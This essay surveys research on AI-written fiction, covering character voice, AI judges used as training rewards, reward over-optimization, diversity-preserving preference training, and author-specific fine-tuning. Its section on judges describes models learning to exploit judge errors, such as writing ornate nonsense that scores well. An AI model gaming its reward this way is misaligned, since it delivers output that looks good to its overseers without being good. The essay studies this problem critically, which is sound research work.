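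The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the voice comes from the pretraining text. Characters in television drama often announce their feelings, and self-help books teach people to talk like the first Ines. Base models are trained on this text too. Lu and colleagues' therapists came from base models, which suggests that pretraining supplies the voice, but they had to push the models to get it. The direct test would be to have base and assistant versions of one model write the same quarrels, and count the apologies and validated feelings in each. None of these studies did so.

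### Does better prompting help?

Telling the model how a character speaks helps, though adding more description may not. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer descriptions made simulated people less distinct, and that age and gender alone predicted behaviour better than detailed customer profiles. That work concerned market research, but it fits Konnelly and colleagues' finding that models do more with speech habits than with personalities. A writer might tell the model that the man in the ticket booth never apologises, answers questions with prices and rarely says more than six words.

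Example dialogue also helps. Every model scored higher when the CoSER scenes began with three of the author's own lines, and the gap between a large and a small Qwen model narrowed from 11.5 points to 8.8. Private motives helped too. GPT-4o scored nearly four points lower when its characters had none. For a long story, Fraile Navarro's results suggest that it helps to give the model the character notes again with each new scene.

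Training a model on personas does not always make it better at simulating different people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on personas narrowed the range of people a model could simulate without making any individual simulation more accurate, and that reinforcement learning narrowed the range further.

Prompted speech habits can quickly become tics. Konnelly and colleagues' polite customers kept repeating "Thank you so much!", and their hesitant ones started sentences with "um". Customers whose style was mainly to leave things out, such as the busy multitasker, remained indistinguishable from the rest. The measure detects odd spellings better than omissions, but a man who says only "Nine in summer" is probably among the hardest characters to get an assistant to write.

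## What happens when stories are trained to please AI judges?

An AI judge's mistakes do more harm when a developer trains a model on its scores than when it only scores finished stories. In Yi and colleagues' villain test, the judge took four points off a paranoid king for admitting boredom, but the harm was limited to one performance getting a lower score than it deserved. In training, each mistake becomes a way for the model to earn reward, and the model learns to exploit the mistakes that raise its score most.

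### From judge to reward

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes expert readers with a structured rubric as reliable but expensive. No program can check the quality of a story the way it can check a sum. Reinforcement learning also needs many judgments. If a training run scored 400,000 stories of about 550 words each, one reader spending three minutes per story would need about ten years of full-time work.

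In a common version of this training, an AI judge scores several of the model's stories for each prompt, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. The Olmo 3 team used an AI judge for chat replies, and the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had it grade its own answers.

The judge can be an ordinary assistant told to pick the better of two stories, or a reward model trained on pairs of stories that readers have already compared. If the reward model scores two stories at 1.0 and 0.2, it predicts that readers will choose the first one 69 percent of the time.

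### Over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimizes a model too hard for an imperfect judge's scores. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices within 100,000 pairs of answers. When they optimized a GPT-3 model against these small judges, the small judges' scores kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose and then fell.

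The simplest way to optimize is to write *n* drafts and keep the one the judge scores highest. The distance *d* between the kept drafts and the model's ordinary ones is the square root of the KL divergence, which for this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the judge. Under reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the second *d*, and the curve still peaks and falls. These are the gains from picking the best draft with invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.3 for *β*:

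| Drafts to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With this judge, the best of 60,000 drafts is barely better than the first one.

Random error in a judge's scores wouldn't normally cause the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A story that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better on average, and a story that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Choosing more strictly still improves quality, but only by half as much as the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues conclude that their judges' errors either didn't follow this simple pattern or were not just noise. For example, a judge might badly overrate a kind of text that is rare among ordinary drafts but common among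 the top scorers.

Larger judges and more training comparisons raised the peak. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this sort of damage, did no more than stopping the training early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on compared pairs. The study used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

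None of these experiments tested fiction, and all of them used a model in place of human readers. They show that quality is likely to fall if a developer optimizes hard enough for a judge's scores, but not how soon this would happen with short stories.

### Nonsense that scores well

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained about its prose. One user liked its plot decisions but called the writing "light nonsense" in *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether GPT models could recognize literary nonsense.

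He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten, and repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and later mentions photons that whisper prayers.

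The models rated nonsense highly, consistently scoring it above plainer text even when they reasoned before answering. Heilig published a first experiment of this kind in August 2025, and by March 2026 he had found the effect in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The Star's report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Nonsense also affected judgments unrelated to style. When Heilig added it to an argument, the models could judge the argument more or less favorably.

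Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge, told AFP he wasn't sure that people are so different from AI judges. He may be right, since many readers will give a baffling line the benefit of the doubt if it looks like poetry. Showing people the same sentences the AI judges saw would test this. The result would hardly matter for training, though, because a model that learns from easily fooled people will also learn to fool them.

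*What is Good?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of AI judges, because the DeepSeek model it tested did not simply count impressive words. The study damaged literary texts in various ways and measured how the model's scores changed. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only a little, changes to structure mattered far more, and removing all the literary features at once lowered the scores most. The effects also varied by author. Virginia Woolf's scores depended on her voice, but George Orwell's did not depend on his.

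The two results are compatible. The study notes that the judge may have recognized the famous texts even in simpler words, in which case some of the score reflected the author's reputation. Removing ornament from good prose is also a different test from adding it to empty prose, and a judge could easily pass the first test and fail the second. A model in training would mostly exploit a failure on the second, since adding ornament is easier than writing like Woolf.

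### Did such a judge train GPT-5?

Heilig tested GPT models as judges. These tests don't establish that GPT-5 writes strange images because OpenAI trained it to please a judge with this taste. Heilig points out that companies increasingly use AI models to judge one another's work during development, so the taste could pass from one version to the next. The effect persists up to GPT-5.4, which fits this idea.

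The pattern also fits a simpler explanation. A model that has learned from any source that literary prose is dense with fragments and abstract nouns will write such prose and rate it highly, even if no AI judge ever scored its stories. Hurried human raters could have taught it this. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether AI judges scored GPT-5's fiction in training.

The forum user blamed a high sampling temperature instead. Switching to GPT-5-chat at temperature 0 seemed to fix most of the problems. But GPT-5-thinking had written the odd prose, so the switch changed both the model and the temperature. A high temperature might make a model choose a wrong word occasionally, but it wouldn't make the model give high marks to nonsense someone else wrote.

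Heilig also suspects that OpenAI reacted to his first experiment, because GPT later began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". His published examples might just as easily have been included in newer training text. Either way, recognizing particular phrases did not fix the problem.

An outside researcher could test Heilig's larger claim by training two copies of an open-weight model, one on story scores from a judge that overrates nonsense and the other on scores from a judge that doesn't. If only the first copy filled its stories with nonsense such as whispering photons, the claim would become much more likely, though the experiment wouldn't show what OpenAI did.

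### Judges that learn from readers

Fein and colleagues built a judge from the votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories to shared prompts. They paired two stories only if the one with more votes had been posted later, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with nearly equal counts. In 65 percent of the remaining pairs, the story with more votes was also the longer one, so they removed pairs until this bias was gone. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

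Cleaning the data mattered more than having more of it. A small judge trained on over a million pairs without the length correction agreed with the voters at most 70 percent of the time, and in most cases it strongly preferred the longer story.

The best judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the voters on 78 percent of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary assistants tested, agreed on 73 percent, and some small open-weight models on less than 60 percent. Random guessing would get 50 percent. Training a judge to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 percent.

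Those tests used stories written by people, but a judge used in training has to compare stories written by the model being trained. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the judge's best story 57 percent of the time and its worst 41 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance as a judge.

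The 57 percent is a better guide than the 78 percent to how useful the judge would be as a reward. Agreement would presumably be even lower on two randomly chosen stories, since the 57 percent comes from the two extremes of 64. Agreement may be low partly because assistants' stories for one prompt are so similar that few are clearly better than the others.

The judge has also learned the taste of Reddit's users, who are reportedly more likely than average to be male, educated and middle-aged. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, surprising humour or a clever punchline. A model trained heavily on this judge's scores might well end every story on a punchline, although Fein and colleagues did not train one.

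Collecting more votes would help only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models, and with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If this held for stories, ten times as many pairs as in LitBench would raise the best achievable gain by about 10 percent. However, the formula covers only what a judge learns from the comparisons, and a judge built on a better language model may start with more knowledge of fiction.

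Training an AI judge on the preferences of better readers might help more than adding votes. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu built a writing-quality reward model from professional writers' edits and experts' preferences between passages. Sui used this model to measure quality when comparing it with surprisal. Sui notes that the model was trained on passages of 150 to 400 words, so it wasn't trained to judge whether a story develops what a scene set up twenty pages earlier.

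Sui's results also hint at how a model might exploit the judge, which gave slightly higher scores to sentences that depended less on the preceding story. In a professional's story, such a sentence may be a new turn in the plot, but a model trained to raise its score could produce the same effect by ignoring what came before. The correlation is weak, at about 0.1, so this is only a possibility.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* instead used a rubric to reward particular qualities, such as whether a story made sense and reached an ending. Subtler criteria are harder to score. *Claude and ChatGPT vs. a human annotator on "show, don't tell" features*, a small test on a Hugging Face forum, compared how often four models and a human found "materialized metaphor" in 100 scenes. The human found it in 9 scenes, Grok in none, Gemini in about 2, ChatGPT 5.5 in 40 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. None of the models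 agreed with the human beyond chance.

There was only one annotator, and the definition may be partly at fault, as the post suggests. But a developer who used Claude as the judge to reward this feature would mostly reward scenes where the human annotator saw no such metaphor.

### How hard can a developer push?

A judge that agrees with readers on a fixed set of stories may still be unsafe to train against, because training produces stories unlike those in the set. To test this, a developer would have to train a writing model on the judge's scores and save a copy at, say, five points along the way. Expert readers who had no part in training the judge would then compare each copy's stories with the starting model's, without knowing which was which. This design follows Gao and colleagues' experiment but uses people in place of the large reward model.

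With 400 independent comparisons per copy, a preference of 55 percent would be two standard errors above an even split. The whole test would take 2,000 comparisons, less than a twentieth as many as in LitBench's training set. If the readers' preference rose with the judge's score up to the third copy and then fell, the developer could use the judge up to that point, but only for that model and that kind of story.

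The readers would also need to see many stories from each copy, or they would miss a trick that all the stories share.

Tests that take less compute could rule out a bad judge before any training. The judge should give low scores to new nonsense in Heilig's style, not just to his published examples. It should also mark down damaged versions of good stories that are too obscure for it to recognize. The tests should not reveal who wrote each text, because *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that beliefs about authorship bias both people's and AI models' judgments of literary style.

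During training, a second judge from another company could give an early warning if its scores fell while the first judge's rose. It wouldn't catch flaws that both judges miss, and assistants trained on each other's answers probably share several blind spots.

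## Can preference training be changed to keep originality?

Preference training concentrates probability on the highest-scoring stories even when the scores are right, so a more accurate judge would not by itself make a model's stories less alike. Verbalized sampling works around this by changing the prompt, and Antislop removes particular phrases. Other researchers have changed the training or let the base model write part of the text.

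### The ordinary DPO loss

DPO trains on pairs of stories written for the same prompt, where readers preferred one story, *w*, to the other, *l*. Let *p* again be the starting model's probability for a story, *q* the trained model's, and *b* the strength of the KL penalty. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(*b* log(*q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*)) − *b* log(*q*(*l*)/*p*(*l*)))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, the loss falls as training makes the winner more likely than it was at the start and the loser less likely. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and both stories are 500 tokens long. If training makes each token of the winner 1 percent more likely and each token of the loser 1 percent less likely, the loss drops to 0.31.

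The formula does not account for other stories written for the prompt, so a winner that resembles fifty other winners counts as much as one that resembles none.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's loss by a weight based on how unusual the preferred story is. They measure this as the story's average distance from all the other stories for the same prompt, in meaning, style or both. They rescale the distances so that the most typical story gets a weight of 0 and the weights add up to the number of stories.

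Here is the calculation for four versions of the ferry story, with invented distances:

| Story | Average distance from the others | Rescaled from 0 to 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gives Ines a bed for the night | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A fisherman rows her across | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The man in the booth is her brother | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| The coins narrate the evening | 0.60 | 1 | 3 |

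If readers prefer the coins story to the stranger story, that pair gets a weight of three. If they prefer the fisherman story to the brother story, that pair gets a weight of one third. The method doesn't reward strangeness alone, because training still makes the coins story less likely when it loses to the brother story. But if the stranger story wins, the pair gets a weight of zero, even if that story is the best of the four.

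Suppose readers compare the coins story with the brother story many times and split evenly. Ordinary DPO would not change the two stories' relative probabilities. With these weights, each win for the coins story counts 4.5 times as much as a win for the brother story, as if the coins story had won 82 percent of the comparisons. In theory, the weighting is the same as adding the logarithm of a story's weight to its reward, so it works directly against a bias towards the familiar.

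Chung and colleagues used 421,330 stories from r/WritingPrompts and picked the winners by readers' votes. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories before preference training. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. Two stories are always equally far from each other, so for those prompts the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

The researchers trained a reward model on the votes to score quality. Its scores correlated moderately with the real votes (rank correlation 0.51). The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that the method made texts 23 percent more diverse and lowered the quality score by 5 percent.

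The human judges were five of the researchers, who did not know which model had written each story. For each of 50 prompts, they compared four stories from one model with four from another. They said the weighted Llama had the best story for 68 percent of prompts and GPT-4o for 24 percent, and they found the weighted Llama's set more varied for every prompt. Against ordinary DPO, the weighted version had the best story for 50 percent of prompts and lost on 34 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated its set more varied for 62 percent of prompts and less varied for 26 percent, but they barely agreed with each other on this.

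Even the ordinary DPO version was more varied than GPT-4o and the other assistants, so most of the gain over assistants seems to come from training a base model on stories by many different people. The weighting adds a smaller amount.

The judges also read 100-word summaries instead of the stories. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", all four of GPT-4o's stories are about someone nervous in a new position of power. The weighted Llama's stories include one about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage and one about a child whose family hunts marine spirits. These sound much more interesting in summary, but readers can't see bad prose in a summary. One of the weighted model's dragon stories includes the line "Admiral Elys noticed the admiral's eyes glaze over in horror", although the scene seems to have only one admiral.

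### Adding novelty and surprise

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single weight with a sum of four scores for the winning response: its distance from the other responses, its novelty, its surprise and its quality. The developer chooses how much each score counts. If only distance counts, the method is the same as Chung and colleagues'.

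Surprise is how improbable the response is under another model, Gemma 2 27B. Novelty is how much a response differs from the others in how far apart its words are in meaning. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a response whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel. A reward model supplies the quality score.

Researchers trained the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 42,058 pairs of human answers to psychologists' creativity tests, such as inventing unusual uses for an object. The trained models scored higher than GPT-4o for novelty, diversity and surprise, but the training had used those same measures. Adding a quality score to the training improved quality but reduced whichever other trait the training targeted.

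In 320 blind comparisons, people judged only overall creativity on a sentence-completion task with four prompts. The version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise, without the quality score, beat every model it was compared with.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models gave more unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. This may be partly because their data includes tests of "malevolent creativity". A model that is toxic without being asked isn't necessarily better at writing convincing villains, though some novelists would welcome a less polite one.

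### Choosing different pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* keeps the DPO loss but changes how the training pairs are chosen. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The winner is the most unusual of the high-scoring responses, and the loser is the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A threshold sets which scores count as high or low. At 30 percent, for instance, a winner's score has to be in the top 30 percent of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

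In the best-performing version, a story is "unusual" if the model itself assigns it a low probability. A good ferry story narrated by coins would become a winner, and another clumsy story about a kindly stranger would become a loser.

The main result is a 74.6 percent increase in "story diversity" over ordinary DPO, but the model only listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was trained on 5,000 titles, and its reward score was 6.4 percent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the ordinary DPO model included "witness" in 11 of 16 lists.

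The gain was much smaller for actual stories. The researchers had the original Llama assistant, not the trained model, write a one-paragraph story from each of the trained model's word lists. At the 30 percent threshold, the number of different words in the stories was 15 percent higher than with lists from ordinary DPO, and 6 percent higher than with lists from the original assistant. The reward score was about 2 percent below ordinary DPO's, and no human judges read any of the output.

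Chung and colleagues compared this way of choosing pairs with their own method on Reddit stories. Their method produced more variety, but choosing pairs this way usually gave slightly higher quality scores. It also discards most of the stories, which is a drawback when people have to write them.

Reinforcement learning can reward variety too. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) score a group of answers together, using a determinant that shrinks as the answers become more alike. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², so two identical answers get 0.

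Rewarding a rare story makes it more common. *Creative Priming* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by training a separate model to write a "primer" that comes before the story. Only the primer model learns from the reward, so the training doesn't reinforce any particular story.

### Bringing the base model back

The base model already has the variety that these methods try to recover. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) use the base model to make better DPO pairs. They collect answers from the base model and the assistant, have the assistant rewrite the base model's answers, and filter the results for safety and instruction following. For fiction, this might combine the base model's plots with the assistant's prose, which would make the plots more varied but not the style.

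Wang and colleagues let a base model choose the uncertain words in an assistant's text, a method that involves no training. A writer could adjust the threshold for what counts as uncertain. If the base model gives "tin" a probability of 60 percent in the ferry story, the assistant picks the word when the threshold is 50 percent, but at 70 percent the base model picks it and may write "sock".

They tested Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on chat requests and stories, and report a 21.3 percent joint improvement in diversity and quality over the best rival methods that need no training. Pairing two assistants brought almost no improvement, so the method needs the base model. Annotators judged the mixed answers more creative than the assistant's for 80 percent of prompts in one set of general requests and 62 percent in another.

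In long stories, the mixture produced more varied turning points and levels of emotional intensity. The annotators did not read these stories, and the quality measure was how predictable the text was to the assistant. That is a poor measure of literary quality, since it favours the expected continuations that make assistants' fiction dull. Shifting the mixture too far towards the base model also made some texts stop early.

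Running two models is expensive, and many developers never release the base version. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, therefore train a single model to imitate the mixture. They generated 12,000 answers to 4,000 writing prompts with Wang and colleagues' method and tagged the stretches that came from the base model. They then trained assistants on the tagged text, using supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. The finished model inserts the tags itself as it writes and switches to a looser style inside them.

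These are the results on story prompts, before and after the training:

| Model | Variety of meaning | Variety of plot | Relevance to the prompt (out of 5) | Writing quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 → 0.46 | 0.37 → 0.55 | 4.0 → 3.4 | 5.9 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 6.2 → 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.25 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 4.9 → 4.3 | 5.8 → 6.3 |
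| Qwen3 8B | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 3.4 → 3.0 | 6.6 → 6.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.25 → 0.30 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 4.8 → 4.0 | 7.4 → 6.3 |

GPT-5 mini judged plot and relevance. For plot, it treated each story as a graph of characters and events and estimated how many changes would turn one graph into another. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's reward model scored the writing.

Plots became more varied in all five models, but also less relevant to the prompt. Some of the variety probably comes from ignoring the prompt, because a story that departs from it will differ from those that follow it. Sahu and colleagues found the same in the Llama model from *Creative Preference Optimization*, whose relevance score was only 3.1. Low relevance matters to someone who needs a particular scene, but it might not matter to a reader who never saw the prompt.

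Three students compared sets of five very short stories by the original and retrained Llama. They found the retrained model more creative in 70 percent of comparisons and more diverse in 57 percent, which is too close to half to mean much. The students agreed on quality less often than chance would predict, so Sahu and colleagues left that result out.

In the same tests, letting two models take turns did not always make stories more varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, the mixture's stories were less varied in meaning than the assistant's own (0.26 against 0.31) and about equally varied in plot. With Qwen2.5 7B, the mixture's stories were more varied on both measures, so the benefit for stories evidently depends on the model.

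Changes to DPO may also come too late, since some models lose most of their variety at SFT. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that a modified form of SFT closed about 85 percent of the gap in story variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its fine-tuned version. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts even earlier, by training the base model on more creative writing. It then restores the model's ability to follow instructions by adding an adjustable share of the difference between the assistant's parameters and the original base model's.

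### Openings and emotional arcs

Most of these studies measure variety by the distance between texts' embeddings or by the number of different words. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Variety in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to hidden preferences in the training signal, which the model learns to exploit and training then amplifies.

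Methods that weight or select stories by embedding distance have a serious problem, because stories with very different subjects can still begin and end the same way. A story about a bear prince and one about a family of divers could both open with someone waking up and end in quiet acceptance. If readers slightly prefer such endings, each pair teaches the model to write them, and a weight based on subject matter doesn't prevent this.

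Adding emotional arcs to the distance measure would probably make arcs more varied. But the model could then start repeating one kind of narrator or last line, and researchers would have to notice each new habit before they could correct it. Having the base model write some of the words has the advantage that no one needs to list the habits in advance. The workshop paper's result is a good reason to test those models for arcs and openings too.

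### Does a reader need variety?

People usually read one story at a time, so someone who reads a good story about a lighthouse keeper loses nothing if the model has written it ten thousand times for other people. Human authors also repeat themselves, and nobody thinks less of Kafka because his stories resemble each other. Chung and colleagues compare their model's variety with that of a forum with thousands of contributors, whose variety no single author could match.

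Variety is also easy to add without making the stories better. A program could add a randomly chosen setting, profession and secret to each prompt, and the resulting stories would differ a great deal but could all be dull. Karouzos and colleagues found a sharper conflict between quality and variety in creative writing than in any of their other tasks.

But unlike Kafka, an assistant with a billion users writes for people who would otherwise have read many different authors, and anyone who reads several of its stories will start to recognise them. Variety also directly benefits novelists who generate twenty drafts and keep one.

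For the reader of a single story, variation within the story matters more than variation between stories. Li and colleagues argue that shifts of theme and mood are part of a fiction writer's task and should not be removed as noise. The two kinds of variety may have a common cause, because a model that strongly favours the most likely continuation will do so throughout each story and from one story to the next. But one can occur without the other. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the base model contributed most at the beginning and less as the text went on. A story made this way might have an original premise but develop it much as the assistant would.

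Separating these benefits would require readers to judge both the best of several stories from each model and a single story picked at random. Chung and colleagues' judges did something close to the first task, using summaries. None of the five main studies had people compare single complete stories.

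## Can training on an author's books undo the effect?

Developers can also keep an assistant's preference training and train the finished model further on good books. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tried this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025, revised 2026). Expert readers strongly preferred human writing to the prose of three ordinary assistants. After the researchers trained one of the assistants on an author's complete works, the experts slightly preferred its prose to the human writing. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to write short literary passages that experts like. It is weaker evidence about the effects of alignment training, because the study included no base model.

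### The contest

The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and George Saunders. Three writers imitated each author. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of another real passage, and used these to write a new version of that passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

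The researchers then bought the books of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. If one of the novels had contained the ferry scene, GPT-4o might have summarised it as a woman reaching a harbour too late and finding a man counting coins. The copy would have learned to respond to that summary with the novelist's own paragraph. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except that the example answers came from a novelist's books. The researchers left the contest passages out of the training.

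Judges compared one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one or, in a separate task, the one closer in style to the author's original. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online.

### What the odds ratios mean

The study reports its results as odds ratios. Suppose readers compare 100 pairs and choose the AI excerpt 60 times. The odds of choosing the AI are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the odds of choosing the human are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing 1.5 by 0.67 gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean an even split, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. Because this calculation in effect squares the odds, a moderate lead produces a large number. The percentages in this table are the shares of choices that went to the AI, worked out from the odds ratios:

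| Readers and question | Prompted only | After training on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The paper describes the experts as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over the prompted excerpts, but they chose the human writing less than three times as often, which is still a large margin.

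The experts' later preference for AI on quality was much smaller, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 63 percent based on 270 judgments. Training also helped the AI more with style than with quality, as one would expect from training on a single author.

The two columns differ in more than the training, since the prompted results average three models and 50 authors, and the trained results cover only GPT-4o and 30 authors. The companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, allows a closer comparison because it reports prompted GPT-4o separately. Three experts judged each pair, and a majority preferred prompted GPT-4o on quality in 12 percent of pairs and the trained copies in 62 percent. The lists of authors still differ, but that probably can't explain such a large change.

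The trained copies won most of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. That result mostly reflects general readers' taste, because 21 general readers and only three experts judged each pair. For six authors, the trained copy did no better against the human writers than the prompted models had.

### Why experts and general readers disagreed

General readers preferred the assistants' writing before any extra training. In the companion paper, 131 lay judges tended to praise excerpts that flowed well or were easy to follow, which helps explain this preference. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The experts wrote longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's point of view or an image that worked. They marked excerpts down for explaining what the characters' actions had already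 made clear.

The experts also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On quality, the experts' agreement was 0.41 for the prompted excerpts and 0.67 for the trained ones, where 1 is perfect. The general readers' agreement was 0.08 and 0.12. The general readers' 57 percent therefore reflects many different tastes with a slight overall lean towards AI, rather than a shared standard that the assistants met. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* cites a blind quiz in *The New York Times* that found a similar lean, with 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferring the AI passages.

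The wording of the question may have contributed. Readers in the quality task were asked to consider coherence, effectiveness and fluency, defined as "natural and smooth writing". Assistants are very good at smooth writing, and a question about surprise or originality might have produced a different result. But the experts saw the same wording and still rejected the prompted excerpts.

### What changed in the prose

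In one of the contest passages, a man called Kant comes out to everyone he knows by email and finds the kind replies anticlimactic. Prompted GPT-4o compared his next few weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ended by explaining that his hero's journey had no villain. All three experts preferred the human version. The copy trained on Tony Tulathimutte's two books wrote a ruder, funnier and more rambling paragraph, which all three experts preferred to the same human text. A lay judge who compared those two versions had to reread the AI one and found the human one clearer.

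Another passage, based on Han Kang's *The White Book*, describes a woman who gives birth alone and watches the baby die. Prompted GPT-4o called the baby's life "a candle flickering in a relentless wind". The trained copy called the newborn "as thin as a rat". The prompt required the death, so neither version softened what happened, but the prompted one described it with stock metaphors.

Training also made the excerpts harder for AI detectors to identify. Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts, 3 percent of those from the trained copies (one of 30) and none of the human ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those with higher AI scores.

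The researchers' analysis only partly supports their conclusion that training reversed the experts' preference by removing quirks such as clichés. Cliché density accounted for 16 percent of the link between detector scores and experts' choices, and three stylistic features together accounted for 25 percent, so most of what the experts disliked about the prompted excerpts is still unidentified. The link disappeared after training, but only one excerpt was flagged, which left little variation for any feature to explain.

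### How fair was the contest?

The trained copies had help that the human writers apparently did not. The researchers generated a new excerpt whenever one repeated the author's original or left out required content, then had GPT-4o fix grammar, spelling and "any other awkward construction". One of the human excerpts printed in the paper still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". The experts' verdict on quality was close enough that a few slips like this could have decided it.

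The contest was also unequal because training used, on average, 583 times as much text as the human writers received in their prompt. The writers could take as long as they liked and chose which authors to imitate, but they may not have been especially good mimics, as the companion paper acknowledges. A scholar who had spent years on one author might have done better. Nobody compared the quality of the AI excerpts with that of the authors' originals, because judges might have recognised the originals. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o can write as well as Han Kang.

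The excerpts were short, and the summaries supplied their plots. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers was fairly confident that the result for style would hold in longer works, because a voice shows up quickly. That seems plausible for voice, but a novelist also has to decide what happens and make it matter 200 pages later, and the contest didn't test either skill.

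### What the writers made of it

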